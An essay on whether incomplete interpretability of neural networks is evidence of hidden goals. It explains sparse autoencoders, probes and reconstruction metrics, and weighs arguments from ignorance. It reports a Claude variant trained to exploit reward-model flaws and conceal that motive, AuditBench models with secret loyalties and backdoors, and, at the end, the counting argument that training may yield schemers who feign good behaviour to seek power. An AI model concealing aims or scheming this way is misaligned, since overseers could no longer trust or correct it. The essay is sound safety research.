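# Whether Incomplete Interpretability Is Evidence of Hidden Goals in Neural Networks

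## What interpretability explains and what a hidden goal would be

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on its weights, a very large number of adjustable settings. Interpretability is the study of how a network's internal workings produce its outputs. Researchers can explain some of what happens inside the large language models behind today's chatbots, but much of it remains unexplained. Some people see this as a reason to suspect that a model is concealing a goal of its own, while others disagree. Judging between these views requires knowing what researchers are trying to explain and what a hidden goal would be.

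### Why a trained network needs investigating

The problem hardly comes up with ordinary software, because a programmer wrote each step and can say what it is for. The developers of a neural network instead write the architecture, which is the fixed pattern of calculations, and a training procedure. The procedure runs the network on many examples, repeatedly adjusting the weights to make the output a little better. Nobody writes down how to translate French or add two numbers. If the finished network can do these things, the method is somewhere in the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to growing a thing rather than building it.

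Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers know every weight in a network exactly. Researchers can also compute the output for any input, and they can change any number in the middle of a calculation and run it again. No biologist has that sort of access to a cell. But researchers lack an explanation at the level above the arithmetic, of which quantities the network represents and how it uses them, so they cannot yet say what many of the numbers are for.

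### Features, superposition and the tools for reading them

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Each number comes from one unit, called a neuron, so a layer of 4,000 neurons produces 4,000 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single neuron typically performs many seemingly unrelated functions. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that stand for something, such as "this text is in French" or "a dog has come up".

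The usual explanation for the overloaded neurons is superposition. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, by letting the features' directions overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colour. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to store a colour. It could use one for red and the other for blue, and lose green altogether. Or it could give the three colours directions 120 degrees apart in the plane:

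- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue: (−1/2, −√3/2)

A mixture is then the sum of its parts, and three features fit into two dimensions, but different mixtures can land on the same point. A dark red, with a third of full red and nothing else, lands on (1/3, 0). So does a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, because its green and blue cancel most of its red. This ambiguity goes away if no colour mixes more than two of the three. Superposition therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that very small networks learn overlapping codes of this sort. In a large model, researchers have to infer the overlap because nobody has the true list of features.

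A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for guessing that list. It learns a large catalogue of directions from many activations, then rebuilds each new activation from a few entries in the catalogue. For example, yellow is full red plus full green, stored in the scheme above as (0.5, 0.87). A good SAE would rebuild it from red and green and leave blue at zero. If the catalogue lacked green, the best the SAE could do would be half a unit of red, with (0, 0.87) left over. This leftover is the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that an SAE fails to rebuild, and in this case it comes from ordinary green.

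A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property they have chosen in advance. To build a probe for French, they would collect activations from French and non-French texts and fit a formula that separates the two sets. Probes are easy to train, but their results are easy to over-interpret. Naseem (2026) warns in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that an accurate probe does not show that the network uses the information. A poor score does not show that the information is absent either, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. In their example, two on-off features are stored in a single number, as the first minus the second. A positive value means that only the first is on, and a negative value means that only the second is. The code fails only when both are on, because the result is zero,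 just as it is when both are off. If each feature is on independently with probability *p*, a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers a share 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance, which is about 99% when *p* is 1%. The best linear formula recovers half, however rare the features are. A researcher with a linear probe would therefore report a weak signal for rare features that the network stores almost perfectly.

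Causal interventions get closer to what a network does with its features. The researcher changes an internal quantity and observes the effect on the output. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model produced "Austin". They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the output became "Sacramento", which is evidence that the Texas features had helped produce the original answer.

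These tools support claims of very different strength. Shi and colleagues set out six levels, from the claim that some information is present in the activations to an account that correctly predicts what the network will do under changes the account was never fitted to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly require a faithful explanation to match the network's intermediate steps, because an explanation that only gives the same answers may describe a different method. A gap is any part of a network or its behaviour that has no tested explanation, so it can include a labelled feature if nobody has tested what the feature does.

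### What would count as a hidden goal

A hidden goal is an aim that meets three conditions. It steers the model's behaviour across situations, so that different outputs serve the same end. The model does not disclose it, even when asked. And it differs from the aim that the developers or deployers intended. "Aim" here means a pattern in which behaviour adapts to circumstances to bring about the same result, which does not require consciousness or anything like human wanting.

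Researchers have made at least one model that fits. Lindsey and colleagues describe a version of Claude that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the auxiliary models that score answers during training. Its training data included fictional documents that listed the flaws. They claimed, for example, that reward models favour chocolate in recipes and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting only some of these flaws, but it began exploiting the others too. It added the extra verse to poems more often, although nobody had trained it to, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised a list of habits. The training also penalised any mention of the flaws, and the model did not reveal its motive when people asked. The researchers wanted the model to have this aim, so whether it counts as unintended depends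 on how the term is defined, but it differs from the aim of the helpful assistant that the model otherwise appears to be.

Several more common things look like this from the outside.

A hidden behaviour is a pattern of output that the model does not disclose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 such behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and secret loyalty to a country. A secret loyalty might amount to a goal if it shaped many kinds of answer to serve one end, but invented citations need not serve any end. A backdoor is narrower still, because it is a response that someone trains the model to give when a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears. A backdoor can have serious consequences even if the model has no goal.

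A bias is a consistent tendency in one direction, and a single output can result partly from a bias and partly from a goal. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model with the reward-model aim answered "chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation and found that the features for reward-model flaws contributed only weakly. Most of the effect came from features for things like herbs, which training had apparently connected directly to chocolate. Yet suppressing the flaw features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the bias and the goal both contributed, in proportions nobody could have determined from the original answer alone.

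An unspoken intermediate step is something the model computes on the way to an answer but leaves out of the output. Texas is one such step, and computing it helps the model do the task the user set.

Aims that belong to a played role are harder to classify. The models in *AuditBench* learned to act as a fictional system called PRISM-4, and the researchers' prompt tells each model that it is PRISM-4. An aim that vanishes along with the role looks like acting, but the role can be the one in which everybody meets the model. In the model with the reward-model aim, according to Lindsey and colleagues, a feature for the flaws was active on all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant, but on only one of the same 100 without that format. The aim belonged to the Assistant character. Users hardly ever deal with anything else, so calling that character a role does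 not make the aim harmless. Its importance depends on how much of the model's use the role covers.

A model can also make a false statement confidently through ordinary error, without the statement serving any goal. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that by default push it towards replying that it can't answer, and features for familiar names that switch this default off. When a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person, these features may still switch the default off, and the model then makes up an answer.

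*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) uses a much broader definition. It applies the term "hidden intentions" to covert patterns in a model's outputs that can steer what users believe or do, including patterns that may arise by accident in training. Its ten categories include vague answers and overcautious refusals. For each category, the researchers tried five prompts and three public models, and every model produced at least one example. That is unsurprising with such broad categories, and the paper claims only that the patterns exist, not that they are frequent. Two people can therefore disagree about whether hidden goals are common only because they define them differently. An overcautious refusal is worth fixing, but it is very weak evidence that the model pursues a concealed aim.

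### Two test cases

Arithmetic is a good first test of the definition because it seems to meet more of it than it should. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One estimates a total near 92, the other works out that the last digit must be 5, and together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook procedure of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens, so it did not disclose its real method. That method also recurs across situations, since the feature that handles a 6 plus a 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in the dates of journal citations.

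The two paths are still not a hidden goal, because they are a means of getting the right sum, which is what everyone wanted. The model's wrong description of its method doesn't have to be a lie either. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but has to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. The explanation it learned doesn't match the method it learned. A model's account of itself can therefore be false without any aim behind the falsehood.

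Suppose a model used as a cooking assistant secretly favours one company's products. It keeps recommending the same brand of mixer and never mentions any connection with the maker. This could happen in at least three ways.

The business that runs the assistant may have told it to promote certain products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models with a persuasive objective used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored products 96 percentage points more often than for the alternatives. Without such an objective, the difference was close to zero. Such an instruction may well deceive the customer, but the aim is what the business intended, so the hidden agenda belongs to the business.

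Or the brand may appear often and favourably in the training data. The model then has a bias, and it will keep naming the mixer whether or not this benefits the company.

A model with a hidden goal of benefiting a company would change its tactics to suit the situation. It would still feature the company's mixer in a cake recipe, but it would also discourage a customer who wanted advice on suing the company. Where open praise would arouse suspicion, it would stop praising the company and list more of its rivals' faults. No single transcript about cake can distinguish such a goal from a lean toward the company, and neither can a bare reply from the model that it has no favourites. Distinguishing them requires situations in which a lean and a goal would lead to different outputs.

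### Three questions

Arguments about the unexplained part of a network tend to run three questions together.

A gap in our explanation of a model makes a hidden goal more probable only if such gaps tend to be larger, or in different places, in models with hidden goals than in models without them. The size of the gap in one model isn't enough to show whether such a difference exists.

Whether a search that finds nothing makes a hidden goal less probable depends on how often the search would have found one that was there. Researchers can estimate this by running the search on models in which they planted secrets themselves.

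While interpretability remains incomplete, what people should do and say depends on how likely hidden goals are, how much harm a mistake would do, and how burdensome the available precautions are. People also need to be honest about which parts of a model anyone has explained.

Someone can hold, without contradiction, that the gap in interpretability is no evidence of a hidden goal, that present searches are too weak to rule one out in a model, and that the model should not have unsupervised access to a company's servers.

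## What the unexplained part of a network consists of

When researchers say they can't explain part of a network, they may mean that a tool reconstructed its activations poorly, that nobody has named what the tool found, or that nobody has tested the network on the relevant input. These gaps have different causes, and closing one doesn't necessarily close the others.

### Five kinds of gap

Reconstruction error is the easiest gap to measure, because researchers can subtract the rebuilt activation from the original. A larger catalogue, or more entries per activation, usually reduces it. But a small error doesn't guarantee a good explanation, because the entries also have to mean something. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an infinitely large catalogue could hold a separate entry for every possible activation. That catalogue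 would rebuild every activation perfectly but explain nothing.

A feature can be missing from the catalogue or listed there without a label. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but a catalogue of 34 million entries had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. A missing feature need not cause a large reconstruction error. An SAE with no entry for Camden could rebuild much of the activation from entries for London and for place names.

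Researchers can count missing features only where they have a list of what should be there. Shi and colleagues describe tests on a model trained on chess games, where the state of the board provides that list. The best SAEs scored 0.48 out of 1 for having features that matched properties of the board, compared with 0.11 for SAEs trained on a network with random weights. Linear probes on the trained model scored 0.98, so the model contained information that the SAEs had not separated out. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 directions they had chosen. Two common types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions. A third type recovered 99.9% of them in the same setting, so the number of missing features can depend heavily on the tool. Accounting for the missing features would take better catalogues, training text in which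 those features come up, and a great deal of labelling.

Labels can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" did well in an automatic test because the test mainly measured whether a label covered the cases in which the feature was active, and gave too little weight to the other uses of "stop", in which it was inactive. This problem gets worse as catalogues grow and their features become more specific. To catch it, researchers have to try inputs that fit the label and see whether the feature responds, then change the feature and see whether the output changes as it should if the label is right. In a search for hidden goals, a wrong label can do more harm than a missing one, because a searcher would probably pass over a feature labelled "politeness" even if it tracked whether anybody was checking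 the answer.

Knowing a network's features doesn't explain how they work together. Researchers can draw graphs of the path from one feature to another, such as from Dallas to Austin, but the usual method holds the model's attention patterns fixed. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so these graphs show what happened to the information but not why it came from one word rather than another. They also include the reconstruction error as extra nodes that nobody has interpreted. In work that Shi and colleagues describe, Marks and colleagues found that about 100 features accounted for most of a small model's behaviour when it matched verbs to subjects. Removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model, so the explanation still depended on parts that had not been interpreted.

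Superposition makes it hard to read the connections from the weights instead. Because features overlap, the apparent strength of a connection between two of them includes a contribution from every other feature that overlaps with either. Some newer methods break up the weights rather than the activations, which might separate real connections from this interference. Researchers have applied these methods to models of up to about 100 million weights, far smaller than chatbot models, and nobody has yet tested the separation on a model whose real connections are known.

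All of this concerns only inputs that somebody has run. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, so nearly all inputs remain untried. The choice of inputs also affects what the tools find. O'Neill and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs trained on general text missed the features behind a chat model's refusals, while SAEs trained on chats found them. More varied testing reduces this problem, but solving it would take an explanation of the mechanism good enough to predict what the model does on untried inputs.

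### What the usual scores measure

Most published percentages describe reconstruction error. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE with a very crude guess:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is an activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, x̄ is the mean activation, and E is the average over many activations. The numerator is the SAE's average squared error, and the denominator is the average squared error from guessing the mean every time.

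Suppose a layer produced only one number, and its values on four inputs were 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5, so guessing the mean each time gives squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, or 20 in total. If the SAE rebuilds the values as 2, 4, 6 and 7, its total squared error is 1. The FVU is 1/20, and a paper would report that the SAE explains 95% of the variance. An FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than guessing the mean, and a bad enough SAE can score above 1.

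Loss recovered measures what the reconstruction error does to the model's output. Loss is a penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next. Researchers replace the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions, let the network finish its calculation, and see how much worse its predictions become. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, gives the usual formula, which in slightly different symbols is:

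Loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the untouched model. L_SAE is the loss when researchers replace the activations with the reconstructions, and L_zero is the loss when they replace them with zeros, so the baseline is a model with one layer disabled.

Replacing the activations with zeros is a very weak baseline. Suppose that the original loss is 2, the loss with the SAE is 2.2, and the loss with zeros is 12. The SAE recovers 9.8 of the 10 points lost, or 98%. If a less damaging baseline, such as the mean activation, gave a loss of 4, the same SAE would recover only 90%. A high score against zeros can therefore be misleading. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million entries on OpenAI's GPT-4, and it scored 98.2% for loss recovered. But with the SAE's reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with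 a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

### How 99.96% can leave out a third of the content

Variance explained has a different weakness because its formula uses squares. If activations are spread ten times as widely in one direction as in another, the wider direction counts a hundred times as much. An SAE can then get nearly all of its score from reconstructing one direction accurately.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this happens in several widely used models. These models produce a few enormous values at certain positions in a text. Earlier research found that the values can be mostly independent of the input, and that they draw attention towards the positions where they occur. As a result, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lies along one direction, called the first principal component or PC1. Delisle and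 Tan call the variance in all the other directions the content variance, and they split the score accordingly:

FVU_total = w1 × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w1) × FVU_content

The weight w1 is PC1's share of the variance. Suppose that w1 is 0.99, and that an SAE rebuilds PC1 perfectly but leaves 30% of the content unexplained. Then:

FVU_total = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003

A paper would report this as 99.7% of the variance explained. An SAE that reconstructed PC1 and none of the content would still explain 99% of the variance.

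Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on ten models and found real cases of this kind. Four of them show how poorly the reported score can track the content:

| Model | PC1's share of the variance | Variance explained, as usually reported | Content variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% |

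Qwen has the best score, even though its SAE reconstructs content the least accurately. Gemma's score is poor by comparison, but its SAE leaves out less of the content.

The problem doesn't affect every published SAE. When Delisle and Tan checked SAEs that other groups had released, the two scores nearly agreed for several collections, including Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. For another collection, Qwen Scope, the unexplained share of content was typically about 99 times the reported figure. The ratio fell to about 1.03 when they excluded the extreme activations, which Qwen Scope's developers had also removed in training. How the data is prepared can matter just as much. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale each activation before rebuilding it. For one of them, the ratio was 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones, so there is no one correct figure for the unexplained percentage,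 even for a single SAE.

A reader who sees only the explained variance can't tell which situation applies. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, reports an explained variance of 0.9978 for an SAE trained on an image model and concludes that the SAE preserves most of the information in the activations. That may well be true, but the figure alone can't establish it. In another image model, DINOv2-base, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 96.2% of the variance. An SAE on that model failed to explain only 1.3% of the total variance but 34.3% of the content.

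Limitations of the SAEs caused some of the missing content. At positions with enormous values, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 available entries on features that helped to rebuild PC1, leaving about one for everything else. Delisle and Tan therefore removed PC1 before training and added it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the unexplained share of the content in Qwen from 33.0% to 21.8% without any change to the model. The other models improved by less than 5% of their original error, so this problem explains only a small part of their missing content. Delisle and Tan's SAEs were also fairly small, with four catalogue entries for each dimension of the activations, and were trained on only five million tokens of Wikipedia text. Doubling the catalogue for GPT-2 reduced the unexplained content from about 15% to 13%.

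### Features that change between training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations often find different features when their training starts from different random settings. Delisle and Tan cite work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that only 30% of the features recurred between two runs on Llama-3-8B. This suggests that the features are not a fixed list that researchers have partly filled in.

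Delisle and Tan counted a feature as recurring if the other run had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.7. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Between 44% and 68% of features recurred, depending on the model. They then ranked features by importance, measured by how much deleting each one raised the loss. Surprisingly, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 failed to recur, compared with about 27 in a random 50.

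The explanation is again PC1, and it needs only a little geometry. Say that PC1 is the direction (1, 0, 0). One run might rebuild it by adding two features:

(0.5, 0.87, 0) + (0.5, −0.87, 0) = (1, 0, 0)

Another run might use a different pair:

(0.5, 0, 0.87) + (0.5, 0, −0.87) = (1, 0, 0)

Both pairs reconstruct the activation perfectly, but no feature in one pair resembles a feature in the other, since their cosines are only 0.25. Each pair works because the sideways parts of its two features cancel. If a researcher deletes one feature, the other's sideways part no longer cancels and distorts the activation. The loss jumps, which makes the deleted feature look very important even though the choice of pair was arbitrary.

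Removing the first principal component (PC1) before training made the top features much more stable. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The two Gemma-2 models, in which PC1 is less dominant, already had stable top features. But removing PC1 did little for the stability of the whole catalogue, and a third or more of its features still failed to recur.

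One response would be to train on more data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how far that helps by comparing SAEs trained on small samples with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. Measured by loss recovered, reconstruction was nearly as good with only five million tokens, but the features converged much more slowly. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features strictly matched a feature in the 500-million-token version after five million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million.

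Researchers can also make features more stable by changing the SAE's training objective, but past some point the SAE becomes less accurate. When Delisle and Tan strongly penalized large feature values in Pythia-1.4B, 93% of the features recurred between runs, but the share of the content left unexplained rose from 23% to 54%.

This doesn't make the catalogues arbitrary. Ghosh and colleagues report that Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features carry little of the information that matters for reconstruction or prediction, and that they tend to fall within the same small regions of the activation space in every run. Different runs may divide the same regions into different numbers of features, so the number of features still to find may have no definite value, at least until researchers have a better account of what makes a feature the right one.

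### What the reconstruction error contains

Reconstruction error might consist of ordinary features that the SAE missed, or of something that SAEs can't represent. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) was an early attempt to find out which. "Dark matter" is the paper's name for the variance in activations that SAEs leave unexplained, and the term has no sinister meaning.

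They used published SAEs for three models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, to get about 247,000 activations. They used 150,000 of these to fit the best linear formula for predicting the reconstruction error from the original activation, and tested the formula on the other 97,000. They called the predicted part of the error "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error".

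A toy case shows the reason for this split. Suppose an activation has three numbers, each storing one feature, and the SAE's catalogue lacks the third feature. The error then equals the third number, which can be computed from the activation with a linear formula. Now suppose the catalogue has all three features, but the SAE ignores any amount below 0.1. If the third number is 0.08, the error is 0.08, but if it is 0.5, the error is zero. No linear formula fits that pattern. So missing features tend to produce linear error, while nonlinear error can arise even when the catalogue is complete.

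The linear formulas accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error itself, depending on the SAE and the layer, and 70% to 95% of the variance in its size. Large SAEs mostly did badly on the same tokens as small ones. Engels and colleagues took the part of the error that the formulas could predict as a sign of features that the SAEs had not yet learned. At the middle layers, using larger SAEs reduced this linear error but hardly changed the nonlinear error.

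They also trained one new SAE on the linear part of the error from a Gemma 2 9B SAE and another on the nonlinear part. The new SAEs left about 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear error and about 59% in the nonlinear error. In an automatic test, labels for features from the linear error predicted those features' activity about five percentage points better than labels from the nonlinear error did. Both SAEs therefore found some structure, and the linear error contained rather more that looked like ordinary features. A five-point difference is modest support for the idea that the two parts are fundamentally different, which they suggest only as a possibility. Each part worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear error isn't harmless noise.

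Engels and colleagues then tried to shrink the nonlinear error. A slower but more careful method of choosing entries from the same catalogue reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5%, but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Allowing more entries per activation reduced the nonlinear part. They could also predict some of the nonlinear error from SAE results at the preceding steps of the calculation, which suggests that it partly reflects how features combine, but much of it remained unexplained.

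In 2025, O'Neill and colleagues studied the same question by training SAEs on Gemma 2 using only medical text, about 195,000 questions and answers. General-purpose SAEs train on all sorts of text, so common patterns take up places in the catalogue that could go to rare, specialised ones. The medical SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than the general-purpose SAEs from Gemma Scope. Their catalogues had entries for infectious mononucleosis and for hair cells in the ear, while one of the general catalogues had entries for the word "often" and for forms of the verb "get". The remaining error was smaller, and less of it was linear, as one would expect if the new entries had captured features that the general SAEs had missed.

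The network was the same in both cases, so this part of the gap came from the tool and its training data. But the improvement applies only to medical text, and an SAE with mostly disease-related features would presumably do worse on legal contracts. O'Neill and colleagues also conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a field requires, which goes further than their results. A nonlinear remainder was left, and the tests on artificial activations showed that a smaller error doesn't prove the SAE has found every feature.

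### Why no percentage measures unknown aims

These scores are percentages of different quantities, none of which is a model's aims. FVU is a share of the variance in one layer's activations, while loss recovered is a share of the increase in loss caused by wiping that layer out. Counts of missing features depend on a list that someone has drawn up. Shi and colleagues note that other scores for the unexplained part measure other things, such as the share of paths through a graph that the SAE's features account for, or the share of prompts that researchers could explain. These figures can't be added together or substituted for one another.

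An aim could also have almost no effect on any of these measures. Suppose an aim mattered for only one token in 10,000, and an SAE missed it completely, raising the loss by 5 on each of those tokens. The average loss would rise by only 0.0005. Delisle and Tan's standard SAE raises Qwen's average loss by about 0.115, more than 200 times as much. A researcher could not tell from the average increase whether the SAE had captured the aim.

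A goal can also appear in the part of a network that researchers have explained, as it did in the version of Claude trained to exploit flaws in reward models. In other models, the unexplained part has turned out to include knowledge of London boroughs and the symptoms of glandular fever.

For Qwen, the 33% unexplained is the share of variance in one layer, excluding one direction, that one kind of SAE failed to reconstruct on Wikipedia text. It is therefore not a one-in-three chance of a hidden goal, nor does it mean that a third of the model's aims are unknown.

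## Arguments that move from ignorance to a hidden goal

The most direct argument from the gap to a hidden goal needs only three premises:

1. Part of the network is unexplained.
2. A hidden goal could be in that part.
3. Nobody has shown that it isn't there.

The conclusion is that the network probably has a hidden goal.

The premises are true of any large language model in use today, at least if "could" means that researchers can't rule the goal out. But researchers also can't rule out many other things, most of which are false. "Probably" means that a hidden goal is more likely than not, but none of the premises concerns how likely one is.

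The same premises would support a benign hidden goal just as well. Suppose a bank uses a model to sell investments, and someone claims that the model's main hidden goal is to protect customers from bad ones. Part of the network is unexplained, this goal could be in that part, and nobody has shown that it isn't there. If these premises made the claim probable, they would also make it probable that the model's main hidden goal is to help a rival bank. The two claims can't both be more likely than not, because at most one can be true.

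The conclusion would be reasonable if an extra premise were true, such as "most networks trained in this way develop hidden goals". But the gap in the explanation would still add no support, because the same conclusion would apply to any network trained in this way, even one that nobody had tried to explain.

### The mirror argument

People can also make the same mistake in the other direction, by arguing that a model has no hidden goal because researchers haven't found one. Suppose the researchers only asked the model. A model with a hidden goal wouldn't disclose it, so it would give the same answer as a model without one.

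If a search would have found any hidden goal in a network, and it found none, then there is no hidden goal. If the search would only probably have found one, finding none still makes a hidden goal less likely.

Arguing directly from ignorance to a hidden goal requires the premise that if a model had no hidden goal, researchers would have shown this by now. That premise is currently false, because researchers can't fully explain any large model. Even a harmless one would have a large unexplained part and no proof that it lacks a hidden goal. The premise could become true if researchers developed a method that showed nearly every harmless model to have no hidden goal. Failing to show this for a particular model would then be a reason to suspect it.

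### When arguing from ignorance is reasonable

Logicians call both of these arguments from ignorance, because they infer that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false, or false because nobody has shown it to be true. The name goes back to John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). *On Arguments from Ignorance* (Hinton, 2018) points out that Locke was describing something different, a debating tactic in which one person requires the other "to admit what they allege as a Proof, or to assign a better". A modern version would be "Tell me what those million features do, or admit that the model is deceiving us." Someone who can't say what the features do doesn't have to accept the accusation.

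Irving Copi, who wrote a widely used logic textbook, treated the modern form as a fallacy but allowed an exception. If qualified investigators would have found evidence of an event had it happened, their failure to find any is a good reason to think it didn't happen. This exception applies only when the event would leave traces that the investigators' tools would detect.

The philosopher Douglas Walton was more generous to such arguments. His *Arguments from Ignorance* (1995) describes many everyday cases in which people use them properly, along with notorious misuses such as the Salem witchcraft trials. Hinton discusses two of Walton's other examples, which are very different from each other. In one, a thorough FBI investigation of a suspect finds nothing. Concluding that the suspect is innocent is reasonable if the investigation would have found evidence had the suspect been guilty, which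 is much the same as Copi's exception.

In the other example, somebody at a firing range doesn't know whether a gun is loaded, and Walton thinks it prudent to assume that it is. Hinton agrees that the caution is prudent but rejects the inference that the gun is loaded. A loaded gun and an empty one look alike from a distance, so not knowing is no evidence either way. It is sensible to conclude only that the gun might be loaded, and to handle it accordingly. Hinton makes the same point with roulette, where it would be foolish to bet one's entire fortune on black, but that is no reason to believe that black will lose. Likewise, a company can keep a model off its servers in case it has a hidden goal without believing that the goal exists.

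Some people go further and treat the lack of evidence for a secret as evidence that there is one. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional hearing that the lack of subversive activity on the West Coast was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He thought saboteurs were waiting for the right moment. The coast would have been quiet if saboteurs were waiting, but also if there were none.

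Inferring a hidden goal from a model's good behaviour is the same mistake, because a harmless model would behave well in tests at least as often as one waiting to act on a hidden goal. Good behaviour can't rule out a hidden goal, though, since a model waiting to act on one would also behave well.

### A drug trial and a searched room

Suppose 300 people take a new drug for six months and none develops liver damage. If the drug damaged the liver of one patient in 100 within that time, the chance of seeing no cases would be only about 5%, so the trial is good evidence against a risk that high. If the drug harmed one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be about 97%, so the trial is very weak evidence against a risk that low. If the damage took ten years to appear, a six-month trial would miss it however many people took part.

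"We found no harm" therefore means little unless we know which harm is meant and how likely the trial was to reveal it. Similarly, a test that would catch a hidden goal affecting every conversation might miss one that affects only conversations about a single company.

Part of the direct argument's appeal may come from a different effect, which a search for a missing cat illustrates. Suppose there is an even chance that the cat is in a bedroom. If it is there, it is equally likely to be in any of ten places, one of which is a locked cupboard. The owner searches the other nine thoroughly and doesn't find it.

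Before the search, there was a 5% chance that the cat was in the cupboard and a 50% chance that it was outside the room. Only those two possibilities remain, so the chance that it is in the cupboard has risen to 5/55, or about 9%. But the chance that it is in the room at all has fallen from 50% to about 9%.

In the same way, as researchers explain more of a network without finding a hidden goal, the unexplained part becomes the most likely place for one, but this doesn't make a hidden goal more likely to exist. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a cat in a room, a goal may be spread throughout a network, and because researchers can look straight at a feature and mislabel it. Both problems make the search less reliable, but neither makes the unexplained part evidence of a hidden goal.

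### Who has to prove what

Arguments about hidden goals often turn into disputes over the burden of proof, with one person asking for proof that the model has a hidden goal and the other asking for proof that it doesn't. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of exchange "burden tennis".

Hinton quotes a rule from the argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst that whoever makes a claim has to defend it if asked. Under this rule, "this model has a hidden goal" and "this model has no hidden goal" both need support. So does "nobody knows yet", but it usually needs less, because the speaker only has to show that the evidence so far doesn't settle the question.

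Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecutor, partly because many people think it worse to convict an innocent person than to let a guilty one go free. An acquittal therefore doesn't establish that the defendant is innocent. For similar practical reasons, a regulator might require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. That would be a rule about what to do under uncertainty, and a developer's failure to meet it would not by itself show that the model had a hidden goal.

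### Counting the goals that training could produce

The direct argument lacks a premise about how often training produces hidden goals. The counting argument is meant to supply one by considering which goals training could produce. It concerns an especially worrying kind of hidden goal, found in models that Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls "schemers". These models perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for themselves or for other AI systems.

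Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, a limited period such as one game. A model that isn't a schemer needs a goal closely tied to the coins. Its goal might be the coins themselves, the reward, or round gold objects in general if coins are the only such objects in its training.

A schemer's goal could be almost anything that extends beyond the episode, such as maximizing the number of paperclips over all time. If the model understands that it is in training, and doing well now would help it gain power later, any such goal gives it a reason to perform well. So good performance is compatible with far more scheming goals than other goals. The conclusion is that, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

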